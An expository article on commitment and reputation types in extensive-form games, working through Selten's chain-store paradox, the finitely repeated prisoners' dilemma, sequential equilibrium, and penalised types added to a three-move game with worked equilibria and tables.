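# Small-probability commitment types in extensive-form games

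## What problem is a small-probability type meant to solve?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others choose. Most of its models assume that all players know one another's payoffs, the numbers that represent how much each player values each result. A small-probability commitment type relaxes this assumption slightly. One player is almost certainly the normal type, who has the payoffs the model describes, but with a small probability ε is a commitment type, who is certain to follow a fixed plan. The other players know ε but not which type they face.

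Economists began using small-probability types around 1980 because the standard way of solving long games gave answers that hardly anyone, including economists, believed. Later in the decade, theorists used a similar construction to find out which of their predictions depend on knowing the payoffs exactly. A game with one shop and one rival is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### Trees, plans and threats

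The example comes from Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015). A chain store, the incumbent, is the only seller in a town. A rival, the entrant, can open a shop there or invest her money elsewhere. If she enters, the incumbent either fights her with a price war or accommodates her and shares the market.

| What happens | Entrant earns ($ million) | Incumbent earns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
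| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

An extensive-form game represents such a situation as a tree. Each branching point belongs to the player who moves there, each branch is a choice open to that player, and each end of the tree gives a payoff for every player. A player's strategy specifies a choice at every point where that player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. "Fight if she enters" is therefore a strategy for the incumbent even when the entrant stays out.

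A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of the entry game, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates her. In another, she stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Entering would then bring her 0 instead of 1, and the incumbent, which earns 5 without having to act, would gain nothing by planning to accommodate her. But the plan to fight is a non-credible threat, because once she has entered, a price war would cost the incumbent 2 million and it would rather not fight.

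Backward induction removes threats of this kind. The analyst starts at the last decisions in the tree, finds each mover's best choice, replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs, and works back to the root. The incumbent accommodates because it gets 2 rather than 0. The entrant foresees this and enters because it gets 2 rather than 1. In 1965, Reinhard Selten generalized the idea as subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts from a single point and that the players could play as a game of its own.

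### The chain store in twenty towns

In 1978 Selten published a longer version of the entry game that challenged this reasoning. The chain store has branches in 20 towns, with one potential entrant in each. The entrants decide one after another, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns, and the chain store cares about its total earnings. The payoffs in each town are those in the table, as given in Rosenthal (1981), *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*.

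In Bonanno's two-town example, the incumbent accommodates the first entrant, although common sense suggests it should fight to frighten off the second. If fighting in town 1 kept the second entrant out, the incumbent would earn 0 + 5 = 5, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 from accommodating both entrants. But town 2 is the last town, so the incumbent has no later entrant to deter and will accommodate there whatever it did in town 1. The second entrant can work this out and will enter regardless. The incumbent's choice in town 1 is therefore between fighting, which earns it 0 + 2 = 2 in total, and accommodating, which earns it 2 + 2 = 4.

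With 20 towns, the same argument applies, starting from the last town. In town 20 the incumbent has no later rival to deter, so it would accommodate, and the entrant comes in. In town 19 a fight would cost money and could not change what happens in town 20, so the incumbent accommodates there too, and so on back to town 1. All 20 rivals enter and the incumbent collects 40, compared with the 100 it would have collected if they had all stayed out.

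An incumbent that ignored the argument could easily do better. Suppose it decides to fight any entrant in the first 17 towns and give way in the last three. If that keeps the first 17 rivals out, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and it fights them all, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, more than the 40 it would earn by giving way in all 20 towns.

Selten did not dispute the logic of the induction. In a passage reproduced in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013), he wrote that he would still follow the deterrence plan if he had to play as the monopolist, and that he "would be very surprised if it failed to work." He had met nobody who intended to behave as the induction prescribes. Mathematically trained people accepted that it was valid but refused to act on it. He attributed this to the limits of human rationality. He thought people decide on several levels,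 only one of which is careful reasoning, and do not always act on the conclusions they reason their way to.

The induction is hard to believe for another reason. A subgame-perfect strategy must specify a choice at every point where a player might have to move, and the 20-town tree has more than 1.7 billion points at which the incumbent might have to respond to an entry. The incumbent's strategy is to accommodate at all of them, even after 19 price wars in a row. The last entrant, having watched all 19, is still supposed to enter, certain that the incumbent will accommodate. Rosenthal raised this difficulty for a smaller game. A player who sees a move that no equilibrium allows has evidence that the other player does not behave as the theory assumes, and it is unclear why she should ignore it.

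### The prisoners' dilemma with a known last round

The same unravelling occurs in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, where two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) give each player 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns b, which is less than 0. They also assume that a + b is less than 2, so that taking turns exploiting each other earns players less than cooperating every round.

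A game tree can show simultaneous choice with an information set, a group of points that the player moving there cannot tell apart. The theorist draws one player's choice first, then joins the other player's two points into one information set, so that the other player must make the same choice at both.

Suppose the players repeat the game N times and both know N. In the last round, both defect because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the round before, both defect again because nothing they do can change the last round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over 100 rounds, each player gets a total payoff of 0, whereas each would have received 100 if both had always cooperated.

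This result is stronger than the one for the chain store because it does not depend on subgame perfection. Selten's game has a Nash equilibrium in which no rival ever enters, but that equilibrium rests on an empty threat, which subgame perfection rules out. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. If some equilibrium involved cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player cooperated with positive probability. That player could gain immediately by defecting in that round, and could then keep defecting. The other player could not punish this further, since the equilibrium already has both players defecting, for a payoff of 0, in all remaining rounds.

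Here the contrary evidence came from experiments as well as intuition. Kreps and colleagues pointed to a very large number of experiments in which both players commonly cooperated for at least some time and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. They also noted that the result depends on there being a last round. If the game never ends, some equilibria support steady cooperation, and others support a wide range of other results. The theory therefore gives very different predictions for a million rounds and for infinitely many, which makes it an awkward guide to long relationships.

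### What the unravelling takes for granted

Both arguments require players to be rational, to have the stated payoffs, and to be sure of this about each other. The first entrant must be sure that the incumbent is rational, sure that the second entrant is sure of it, and so on through all the towns. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Over 20 towns or 100 rounds, the induction relies heavily on the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge.

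Rosenthal used an example to test how far people rely on such assumptions. Player 1 can take a sure sum or pass the move to Player 2, who either leaves both players with nothing or gives Player 1 a million dollars and herself one dollar. A Player 2 who cares only about her own money will take the dollar, so Player 1 should turn down any sure sum below a million. Rosenthal told people that Player 2 was very sensible and permanently anonymous, yet they always named a smaller sum they would accept. This informal poll proves little about how often people doubt one another, but it makes such doubt look reasonable when one player has much more at stake than the other.

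Rosenthal proposed that players attach probabilities directly to one another's choices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, credit him with the diagnosis but place the uncertainty in the payoffs instead. They argue that entrants may not know the incumbent's costs, or may suspect that the incumbent enjoys fighting. Kreps and Wilson model these doubts using a method Harsanyi developed in the 1960s.

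### Doubt as a hidden move by Nature

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) begins with the problem of an infinite regress of beliefs. If I do not know your payoffs, my choice depends on what I believe about them, on what I think you believe about mine, on what I think you think I believe about yours, and so on. Theorists had made little progress on games of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of the rules or the payoffs. They did have a well-developed theory of games of imperfect information, in which everyone knows the rules but some players have not seen every earlier move.

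Harsanyi made games in which players are unsure of the rules tractable by converting them into a familiar kind, in which players are unsure only of past moves. The converted game begins with a move by Nature, a non-player that makes chance moves with known probabilities. This move is a lottery that settles everything the players are unsure about. Each player sees only the part of the result that concerns her, and this private information is her type. Since everyone knows the lottery's odds, nobody is unsure of the rules. The players are unsure only of Nature's move, and information sets can represent that uncertainty. The conversion assumes consistency, meaning that the players' different beliefs all derive from the same lottery. Harsanyi defended this assumption and also considered games in which it fails.

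A player may not know which strategies a rival has. Harsanyi observed that, for the analysis, a strategy the rival lacks is equivalent to one the rival has but would never use because its payoff is extremely low. A theorist can therefore describe a committed player either as someone who has only one plan or as someone who loses heavily by departing from it. Kreps and colleagues mention both descriptions of the player they add to the prisoners' dilemma.

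### Beliefs and sequential equilibrium

Suppose now that Nature makes the chain store a commitment type, one that always fights, with probability ε. Every entrant then moves at an information set with two points, one for each type, and her best choice depends on how likely she thinks each type is. With the payoffs in the table, an entrant who expects the normal type to accommodate will enter if she thinks the probability of commitment is below one half.

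She can learn from what she has seen. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the normal type would have fought an earlier entrant with probability q, then after a fight the probability of the commitment type rises from ε to

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)q).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.25, this comes to about 0.31. If the normal type was also certain to fight (q = 1), the probability stays at 0.1, because a fight would not help distinguish the two types. The revised probability is the incumbent's reputation in the technical sense.

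Subgame perfection does little in such a game. A subgame cannot split an information set, and the entrants' information sets span both halves of the tree. In the 20-town game, the only proper subgames left begin with the incumbent's response to entry in the last town, so empty threats could return everywhere else. Kreps and Wilson (1982) gave a stronger requirement in *Sequential Equilibria*. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, where a belief assigns a probability to each point in an information set. At every information set, the player's strategy must be optimal from then on, given the belief held there and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies, which means they follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

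Bayes' rule does not apply everywhere. If both types of incumbent are certain to fight but the incumbent accommodates, the formula would divide zero by zero. Such an event is off the equilibrium path, meaning that it never occurs if everyone follows the equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson require beliefs there to be a limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if every choice had at least a tiny probability. More than one belief can meet this requirement, and different beliefs off the path can support different equilibria.

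### The analyst's own doubt

So far only the players have been uncertain, but the economist who writes down the game can be uncertain too. She may know who moves when and who sees what, yet be only nearly sure of the payoffs. Her predictions often depend on refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium, such as subgame perfection, that rule out some Nash equilibria as unreasonable. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg (1988) asked what happens to this practice if the model is slightly wrong. If she can reject a result in the game as written, but not in games arbitrarily close to it, she has reason to reconsider the rejection. Dekel and Fudenberg extended the question to predictions that assume only that the players are rational, not that they play an equilibrium.

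Kajii and Morris (1997) later turned this concern into a definition. They call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always those of the original has some equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. The condition is demanding because it covers every such game, and many games have no robust equilibrium, even some with an equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating.

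A small-probability type has two uses. An analyst testing a prediction allows for many conceivable types, including far-fetched ones, and hopes the prediction holds for all of them. An analyst explaining reputation instead picks one plausible type, such as a chain store that likes to fight, and hopes its presence changes the prediction a great deal. Kreps and Wilson found that in the chain-store game, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent likes to fight can keep rivals out whenever more than ten towns remain. Kreps and colleagues showed that a similarly small probability can produce long cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma. But in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) add news about the incumbent's type after each town, and find that if the news is informative enough, rivals need not stay out, however long the series.

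## How is a penalised type added to a game?

To add a commitment type to a game, a theorist puts a move by Nature at the start of the tree, copies the tree once for each type, and changes the payoffs in the unlikely copy. The new payoffs must give the type a reason to follow its plan at every point where it might have to move. One way is to let the type choose freely but subtract something from its payoff each time it departs from the plan, which makes it a penalised type. A game with three moves is enough to show the procedure and find every resulting sequential equilibrium.

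### A game with three moves

The game appears in Reny (1992), *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, and Dilmé (2025) uses it throughout *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*. Player 1 moves first. He can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or continue. If he continues, player 2 can stop, which gives both a payoff of 1, or continue. If she continues, player 1 chooses again between stopping, which gives both a payoff of 0, and continuing, which gives both a payoff of 3. The players' payoffs are always equal, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

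Backward induction gives the best result. Player 1 continues at his last move, because 3 is more than 0. Player 2 foresees this and continues, because 3 is more than 1. Player 1 therefore continues at the start, and each player gets 3.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 stops immediately because player 2 plans to stop. Given her plan, he would get 1 from continuing and 2 from stopping. Her plan doesn't reduce her payoff, since she never gets to move. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because player 2 would expect 3 from continuing if she did get to move.

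The rejection assumes that player 2 is sure what player 1 will do at his last move, even though he has just made a move she did not expect. Reny, like Rosenthal, finds such confidence hard to justify. Player 2 might suspect that player 1 is an odd type who continues at first and then stops, and the perturbed game assigns a probability to his being that type.

### Copying the tree

In the perturbed game, Nature moves first, selecting the normal type of player 1 with probability 1 − ε and the penalised type with probability ε. A complete copy of the original tree follows each selection. The normal type's copy keeps the original payoffs, and the penalised type's copy changes only player 1's payoffs. Player 2's payoff at each terminal node is the same in both copies, because player 1's type changes what he wants but doesn't directly affect her.

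The theorist then redraws the information sets. Player 1 knows his own type, so his decision points in the two copies stay separate and his two types can behave differently. Player 2 has one decision point in each copy and cannot tell which copy she is in, so the theorist joins her two points into a single information set. The perturbed tree has six decision points, not counting Nature's, and eight ends, compared with three decision points and four ends in the original. In the perturbed tree, player 1 has four information sets and player 2 has one.

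Levine and colleagues state the rule for any number of copies. A player at point t in copy n cannot distinguish it from point t′ in copy n′ if she could not tell t from t′ in the original game and what she has learned about Nature's selection does not separate n from n′. Players therefore know as much about one another's moves as they did before, and the only new uncertainty is about which copy Nature selected. If the original game opens with a chance event, the theorist multiplies the probability of each starting point by the probability of the copy.

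### Counting the departures

The payoffs in the second copy still have to make player 1 follow a plan s, here "continue, then stop". Levine and colleagues define m(z, s) as the number of times he must depart from s for the game to reach a given end z, and they set his payoff at z to −m(z, s). If he never moves on the way to z, m(z, s) is zero.

| How the game ends | Player 2's payoff | Normal player 1's payoff | Departures from "continue, then stop" | Penalised player 1's payoff |
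|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue, then player 1 stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue, then player 1 continues | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

In any game, these payoffs make the plan strictly best wherever the penalised type moves. Suppose he reaches an information set after departing from the plan k times. Levine and colleagues assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own moves or what they once knew, so k is the same at every point in the set. He ends with exactly −k if he follows the plan from here on, and with at most −k − 1 if he departs now. Following the plan is therefore better by at least 1, whatever he believes and whatever strategies the others use.

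The argument also covers a type that has already broken its plan. Even after four departures, a fifth still lowers its payoff. The simpler payoff in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2014) lacks this property. It gives the type 1 for following its plan and 0 otherwise, which is enough to make the type start and stay on the plan. But after one departure the type gets 0 whatever it does, so its payoffs no longer determine what it does next.

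For a type that repeats one action throughout a repeated game, Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, suggest a payoff of 1 in each period it takes that action and 0 in every other period. The total over N periods is N − m, where m is the number of periods in which it takes a different action. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change his choices, so when N is fixed, this payoff is equivalent to the counting penalty.

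A theorist may prefer a type that keeps its ordinary payoffs, with the penalties subtracted from them. Let u(z) be its ordinary payoff at end z and K the penalty for each departure, so that it receives u(z) − K·m(z, s). The penalty must outweigh anything the type could gain by departing. After k departures, the type gets at least the lowest ordinary payoff in the tree minus Kk if it follows the plan, and at most the highest minus K(k + 1) if it departs again. Following the plan is therefore sure to be best if K is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest ordinary payoffs. This bound does not depend on ε, so the penalty need not grow as the type becomes rarer.

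A smaller penalty would work in some trees, but not in the three-move game. Player 1's payoffs there range from 0 to 3, and at his last move the penalised type gets 0 from stopping and 3 − K from continuing, so K must exceed 3. If K were 2.5, he would continue at his last move and get 0.5. Player 2 would foresee that both types will continue at the last move, so she would continue too, and both types would continue at the start. Adding this type would therefore not change how the game is played.

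### The three equilibria

With the payoffs in the table, the penalised type always continues at its first move and would stop at its last. The normal type would continue at its last move, because continuing gives it 3 instead of 0. We still need to find how often the normal type continues at the start and what player 2 does if she gets the move.

Let p be the probability that the normal type continues at the start. By Bayes' rule, a player 2 who gets the move believes that she faces the penalised type with probability

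μ = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p).

Stopping gives her 1. Continuing gives her 3 if player 1 is normal and 0 if he is penalised, an average of 3(1 − μ). She therefore continues if μ is below 2/3, stops if it is above 2/3, and is willing to do either if it equals 2/3.

If the normal type always stops at the start, then p = 0 and μ = 1. Only the penalised type continues, so if player 1 continues, player 2 is certain that she faces that type, and she stops. The normal type would get 1 by continuing and gets 2 by stopping, so he is right to stop. This equilibrium exists for every ε above zero, even one in a million, because ε cancels from the formula for μ when p = 0.

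Suppose instead that the normal type always continues. Then p = 1, and player 2 learns nothing from his first move, because both types make it. Her belief stays at ε, and she continues if ε is at most 2/3. The normal type then gets 3, more than the 2 he would get by stopping. If ε is above 2/3, player 2 stops even if she expects the normal type to continue, and the stopping equilibrium is the only one left.

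Between these lies a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. The normal type is willing to randomise only if continuing is worth exactly 2 to him. If player 2 continues with probability r, it is worth 3r + (1 − r), so r must be 1/2. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if μ = 2/3. Putting this into Bayes' rule and solving for p gives

p = ε / (2(1 − ε)),

which is a probability below 1 when ε is below 2/3. The normal type continues just often enough to leave player 2 undecided.

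With ε = 0.1, the three equilibria look like this:

| | Stopping | Mixed | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the normal type continues at the start | 0 | 1/18 | 1 |
| Player 2's belief in the penalised type, if she moves | 1 | 2/3 | 0.1 |
| Probability that player 2 continues, if she moves | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Normal type's expected payoff | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 2's expected payoff | 1.9 | 1.85 | 2.7 |

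In the mixed equilibrium, the normal type continues about 5.6% of the time. Player 2 gets to move in 15% of games, and in two-thirds of those she faces the penalised type.

The continuing equilibrium reproduces the backward-induction result whenever player 1 is normal. In the other 10% of games, player 2 continues, player 1 stops, and player 2 gets 0, the payoff she hoped to avoid. She accepts this risk because her average payoff from continuing is still higher than her payoff from stopping. The stopping equilibrium reproduces the result that backward induction rejected, and the mixed equilibrium comes close to it, since p is roughly ε/2 when ε is small.

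In the original game, player 2's plan to stop was for an event that never happened. In the perturbed game, she gets the move with probability 0.1, and stopping is then her best choice. Bayes' rule determines her belief at that point, so the plan does not depend on a belief chosen to justify it. The normal type would like to show her that he is normal, but she attributes the only move he could use to another type.

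### Which odd type is more likely?

The stopping equilibrium depends on which type is added. Dilmé allows player 1 to be irrational in several ways. Player 1 follows "continue, then stop" with probability 1/n and each other strategy with at least probability 1/n², where n grows as the perturbation shrinks. Dilmé shows that stopping immediately is then an equilibrium for every n ≥ 2.

The threshold follows from player 2's belief. When the normal type stops at the start, she gets the move only if player 1 is one of the irrational types that continue. She stops if she believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that player 1 will stop at the end. "Continue, then stop" must therefore be at least twice as likely as "continue both times", and a ratio of 1/n to 1/n² is high enough once n is at least 2. If the two types were equally likely, her expected payoff would be 1.5 from continuing and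 1 from stopping. She would continue, so the normal type would want to continue too, and the stopping equilibrium would disappear however small the total probability of irrationality.

In one of their proofs, Levine and colleagues add a penalised type for every pure (non-randomised) strategy and make all of a player's penalised types equally likely. In the three-move game, player 1 has four pure strategies and player 2 has two. Adding a normal type for each player gives 5 × 3 = 15 copies of the tree. Equal probabilities would not support the stopping equilibrium if player 2's payoffs stayed the same, so Levine and colleagues also change these payoffs to make a normal player 2 want to follow that equilibrium when player 1 is penalised. This changes the game much more than adding a single type that differs only in its own payoffs.

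Levine and colleagues use a tree of almost the same shape and also fix a gap in the simpler version. In the stopping equilibrium player 2 always stops, so the penalised type never reaches his last move. Nash equilibrium, unlike sequential equilibrium, doesn't require him to choose well there, yet player 2's choice depends on what she thinks he would do. They therefore add a second unlikely type, a player 2 who always continues. Each player now has two possible types and knows only his or her own, so the game contains four copies of the tree. The penalised player 1 occasionally reaches his last move, where he strictly prefers to stop.

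### Restricted choices

A penalty is one of several ways to make a player stick to a plan. Another is to remove the alternatives, as Kreps and colleagues do in the repeated prisoners' dilemma. With a small probability, player 1 has only one strategy available, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The part of the tree where player 1 is limited to tit-for-tat lacks the branches that tit-for-tat would not take.

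This simplifies what player 2 can infer from an unexpected move. Suppose she has just defected and player 1 responds by cooperating. Tit-for-tat never does that, so it becomes common knowledge that player 1 is normal, and by the unravelling argument both players then defect to the end. Cooperating would therefore lower the normal type's payoff in the current round and gain him nothing later, so he defects whenever player 2 has just defected, as tit-for-tat would. Kreps and colleagues prove this step in a few lines.

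They mention in a footnote that they could have left every strategy available and given the unlikely type payoffs that make tit-for-tat dominant. Their results would still hold, but slightly more complicated arguments would have to replace the simple ones from common knowledge. They think the alternative would make it easier to interpret the probability that player 2 assigns to tit-for-tat as player 1's reputation.

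### Penalties and unexpected moves

Harsanyi treated a missing strategy as equivalent to one with an extremely low payoff. The two are equivalent for the player's own choice, but they differ in what others should believe if they see him use the strategy. Others can rule out a type that lacks the strategy, but not a penalised type, who could have used it by accident.

In a sequential equilibrium, beliefs after a move that has zero probability depend on trembles, the tiny probabilities of unintended choices. If some types lack the move, only the others can tremble into it, and the belief follows from that. If the move is penalised instead of removed, every type can tremble into it, and the definition of sequential equilibrium does not fix how often one type does so relative to another.

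The chain store shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that the incumbent is a type that always fights with probability 0.1, and that early in a long series of towns the normal type fights as well. Then nobody expects the incumbent to accommodate. If it does, and the fighting type is λ times as likely as the normal type to make this mistake, Bayes' rule gives the next entrant a belief of

0.1λ / (0.1λ + 0.9)

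that she faces the fighting type. With λ = 0 she is sure that the incumbent is normal. With λ = 1 her belief remains at 0.1, as though nothing had happened. With λ = 9 it rises to one half.

Not all of these beliefs support the equilibrium. In a case with the same ε and with payoffs equivalent to those in the chain-store table, Kreps and Wilson find that an accommodation must bring the belief below 1/16 when more than four towns are left. Otherwise the normal incumbent would prefer to accommodate, because a fight would cost it more than the lost reputation. In terms of trembles, the fighting type must be less than 0.6 times as likely as the normal type to accommodate by mistake. Kreps and Wilson set the belief to zero, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary because other beliefs would also work.

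Weinstein and Yildiz explicitly assume that if a sequence of moves has zero probability for every type except the normal one, player 2 concludes that she faces the normal type, even if the normal type was not expected to make those moves either. This follows from the definition of equilibrium when types have restricted strategies, but payoff types require it as an extra condition, which Weinstein and Yildiz say theorists usually maintain. The condition is natural for a type that represents someone unable to act otherwise, but harder to defend for a type that is merely reluctant, since reluctant people also make mistakes.

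None of this affects the three-move game with the penalised type. Player 2 gets to move with probability at least ε in every equilibrium, so Bayes' rule always applies, and nobody moves after player 1's last choice. Restricting the type to "continue, then stop" would give the same three equilibria.

### Changed tastes

A theorist can also give the unlikely type different tastes and let it work out what to do. Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbent, for example, enjoys fighting. In the units of the chain-store table, it gets 2 from fighting an entrant, 0 from accommodating her and 5 if she stays out. Such a type is more plausible than one that counts departures from a plan, but it still weighs the future, so it may not do what its tastes suggest.

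Kreps and Wilson give an example with two towns in which the incumbent is tough with probability 2/3. In one sequential equilibrium, both types accommodate the first entrant. The second entrant stays out if she has seen an accommodation and enters if she has seen a fight. The tough type gets 2 from fighting an entrant and 0 from accommodating her, but it accommodates the first entrant because this keeps the second one out, which gives it 5. Its total is 5, compared with 4 from fighting in both towns.

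The second entrant behaves as she does because she still thinks the incumbent is tough with probability 2/3 after an accommodation, but lowers this to 1/4 after a fight. Bayes' rule allows these beliefs because nobody was expected to fight. Kreps and Wilson consider the equilibrium unreasonable and exclude it by requiring plausible beliefs, under which replacing an accommodation with a fight in the record can never make the incumbent seem less tough. In this example, accommodating lowers the tough type's payoff by 2, while keeping a rival out raises it by 3. If the penalty for each accommodation were large enough, the tough type would fight even without the condition on beliefs.

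Mailath and Samuelson draw the general lesson that the chosen action must be dominant in the whole repeated game, not just in a single round. Defection is dominant in one round of the prisoners' dilemma, yet a player may cooperate if this will lead the other player to cooperate later.

The same thing can happen in the three-move game if the penalised type is replaced by a player 1 who has the ordinary payoffs except that he gets 4, instead of 0, from stopping at his last move. This type would certainly stop there. But if he expects player 2 to stop when she gets the move, he gets 1 from continuing at the start and 2 from stopping, so he stops at once, like the normal type, and player 2 never gets the move. Her plan to stop is justified only if she believes that a player 1 who continues is this type with probability at least 2/3, and Bayes' rule no longer gives her that belief.

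For some purposes, the theorist wants a type that responds to incentives. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studies a seller who meets a new buyer in each period and privately knows her cost of providing high quality. The cost differs across types, but every type, even the lowest-cost one that the others would like to resemble, would rather provide low quality once a buyer has trusted her. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, no type randomises between high and low quality every time a buyer trusts her. A commitment type in a standard model could do so for ever, because the theorist specifies its behaviour. Pei objects that such a plan does not change when the seller becomes more patient or starts with a better reputation, whereas the behaviour of a type with preferences does.

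## Why must one player be unable to see Nature's choice?

In the three-move game, adding a penalised type with a tiny probability made it possible for the normal type to stop at once, so that both players got 2 instead of 3. Only player 1 knew which type he was. To find out how much the result depends on this, we can keep the payoffs, the plan "continue, then stop" and ε = 0.1, and change only who sees Nature's choice.

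### Who is informed

If both players see Nature's choice, they can solve each copy of the tree separately. In the normal copy, backward induction works as before: both continue, and each gets 3. In the penalised copy, player 2 knows that player 1 will stop at his last move, so she stops first and gets 1. Neither copy affects play in the other, even if ε is 0.9.

If neither player sees Nature's choice, player 1 doesn't know whether the original payoffs or the penalties apply to him, so he averages the two. Stopping at once is worth 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε to him, and continuing to the end is worth 3(1 − ε) − ε = 3 − 4ε. With ε = 0.1, these are 1.7 and 2.6 instead of 2 and 3. He still continues at his last move, so player 2 expects 3 and continues too, and he therefore continues at the start. The same holds for any ε below 3/4. Nobody has private information in this version, so Nature's move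 only changes player 1's payoffs slightly.

The normal type can end up stopping immediately when player 1 sees Nature's choice and player 2 does not. If only player 2 saw it, she would know player 1's payoffs better than he did, a case Levine and colleagues treat separately. This could also undermine the induction, because he might infer something about his own payoffs from her move.

The table compares the three arrangements in which player 2 knows no more than player 1. A proper subgame is any subgame other than the whole game.

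| Who sees Nature's choice | Proper subgames | Player 2's belief in the penalised type, if she moves | Player 1's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0 or 1, and correct | Both types continue |
| Neither | 0 | ε | He continues |
| Player 1 only | 2 | Between ε and 1 | The penalised type continues; the normal type may continue, stop or randomise |

### Lost subgames and the need for beliefs

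Subgame perfection rules out player 2's plan to stop in the original game but not in the perturbed one. In the perturbed game, her two decision points share an information set, so no subgame starts at either of them, as with the chain store's entrants, however small ε is.

*Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen 2005) gives an example of an absurd equilibrium that subgame perfection allows. An entrant is strong or weak with equal probability, and the incumbent cannot tell which. If she enters, the incumbent gets 50 by sharing the market, 0 by fighting a strong entrant and 1 by fighting a weak one, so it should never fight. In this equilibrium she stays out because she expects a fight, and subgame perfection does not rule that out because the only subgame is the whole game. Requiring the incumbent to respond to some belief about the entrant removes the equilibrium, since fighting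 is worth at most 1 under any belief.

In a second version, fighting a weak entrant brings the incumbent 60, and the result depends on how likely the incumbent thinks an entrant is to be weak. If it thinks both types are equally likely, fighting is worth 30 on average, so it shares the market and both types enter. In another equilibrium, both types stay out because the incumbent would believe that anyone who entered was weak with probability 0.9. Fighting would then be worth 54 on average, so it would fight. Bayes' rule allows this belief because nobody enters in that equilibrium. Rasmusen considers the belief implausible, since weak entrants would have to enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

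Removing a game's proper subgames does not by itself change how people play. When neither player sees Nature's choice, the three-move game has no proper subgames, but backward induction still gives the right answer because player 1 cannot reveal what he does not know. Player 2's belief stays at ε whatever he does. When player 1 knows his type, player 2 can learn something about it from his first move, and what she learns depends on what she expects each type to do.

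### A signal that is almost always right

Suppose player 2 receives a private signal about player 1's type, and the signal is right 99% of the time whichever type he is. With ε = 0.1, a "normal" signal reduces the probability that he is the penalised type to about 0.1% before he has moved. That might seem low enough that she should be willing to continue.

But suppose she expects the normal type to stop at once. If player 1 continues after a "normal" signal, she has two possible explanations. Either he is normal and did something the normal type never does, or he is penalised and the signal was wrong. The first has probability zero and the second has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Bayes' rule therefore gives the penalised type a probability of

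0.001 / (0.001 + 0) = 1.

She ignores the signal and stops, so the normal type still does better by stopping at once. The equilibrium survives, as it does in Dilmé's version without a signal, and it would survive even if the signal were wrong only once in a billion times.

This inference can also destroy an equilibrium. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs*, study a game in which player 1 gets 2 by stopping. If he continues, player 2's usual reply gives him 1 and her other reply gives him 3. They add a type of player 1 that always continues, and against that type player 2 prefers the other reply. If the normal type always stopped, player 2 would take any continuation as proof that she faced the added type, and she would choose the reply that gives player 1 a payoff of 3. The normal type would then want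 to continue, so for every ε > 0 the perturbed game has no equilibrium in which the normal type always stops.

In the three-move game, the signal helps player 2 in the equilibrium where both types continue. She learns nothing from player 1's move, so she relies on the signal, continuing after "normal" and stopping after "penalised". This raises her average payoff from 2.7 to about 2.78.

An accurate signal also makes the stopping equilibrium more fragile. Without a signal, player 2 stops if she thinks the normal type continues less than once in 18 games. After a "normal" signal, she stops only if she thinks he continues less than about once in 1,800 games. The equilibrium exists for any error rate above zero, but the lower the error rate, the more certain player 2 must be that the normal type never continues.

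The result changes if the signal can prove that player 1 is normal. Suppose that when he is normal, player 2 receives proof of it with probability q, and otherwise she learns nothing. With proof, she knows he will continue at his last move, so she continues. Without proof, she stops as before. Continuing at the start therefore gives the normal type an expected payoff of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than 2 if q is above one half. Proof that arrives 99% of the time removes the stopping equilibrium, but a signal that is right 99% of the time leaves it in place, because an unexpected move can overturn a strong belief but not knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, uses one formal structure for what players know about payoffs and another for what they initially believe.

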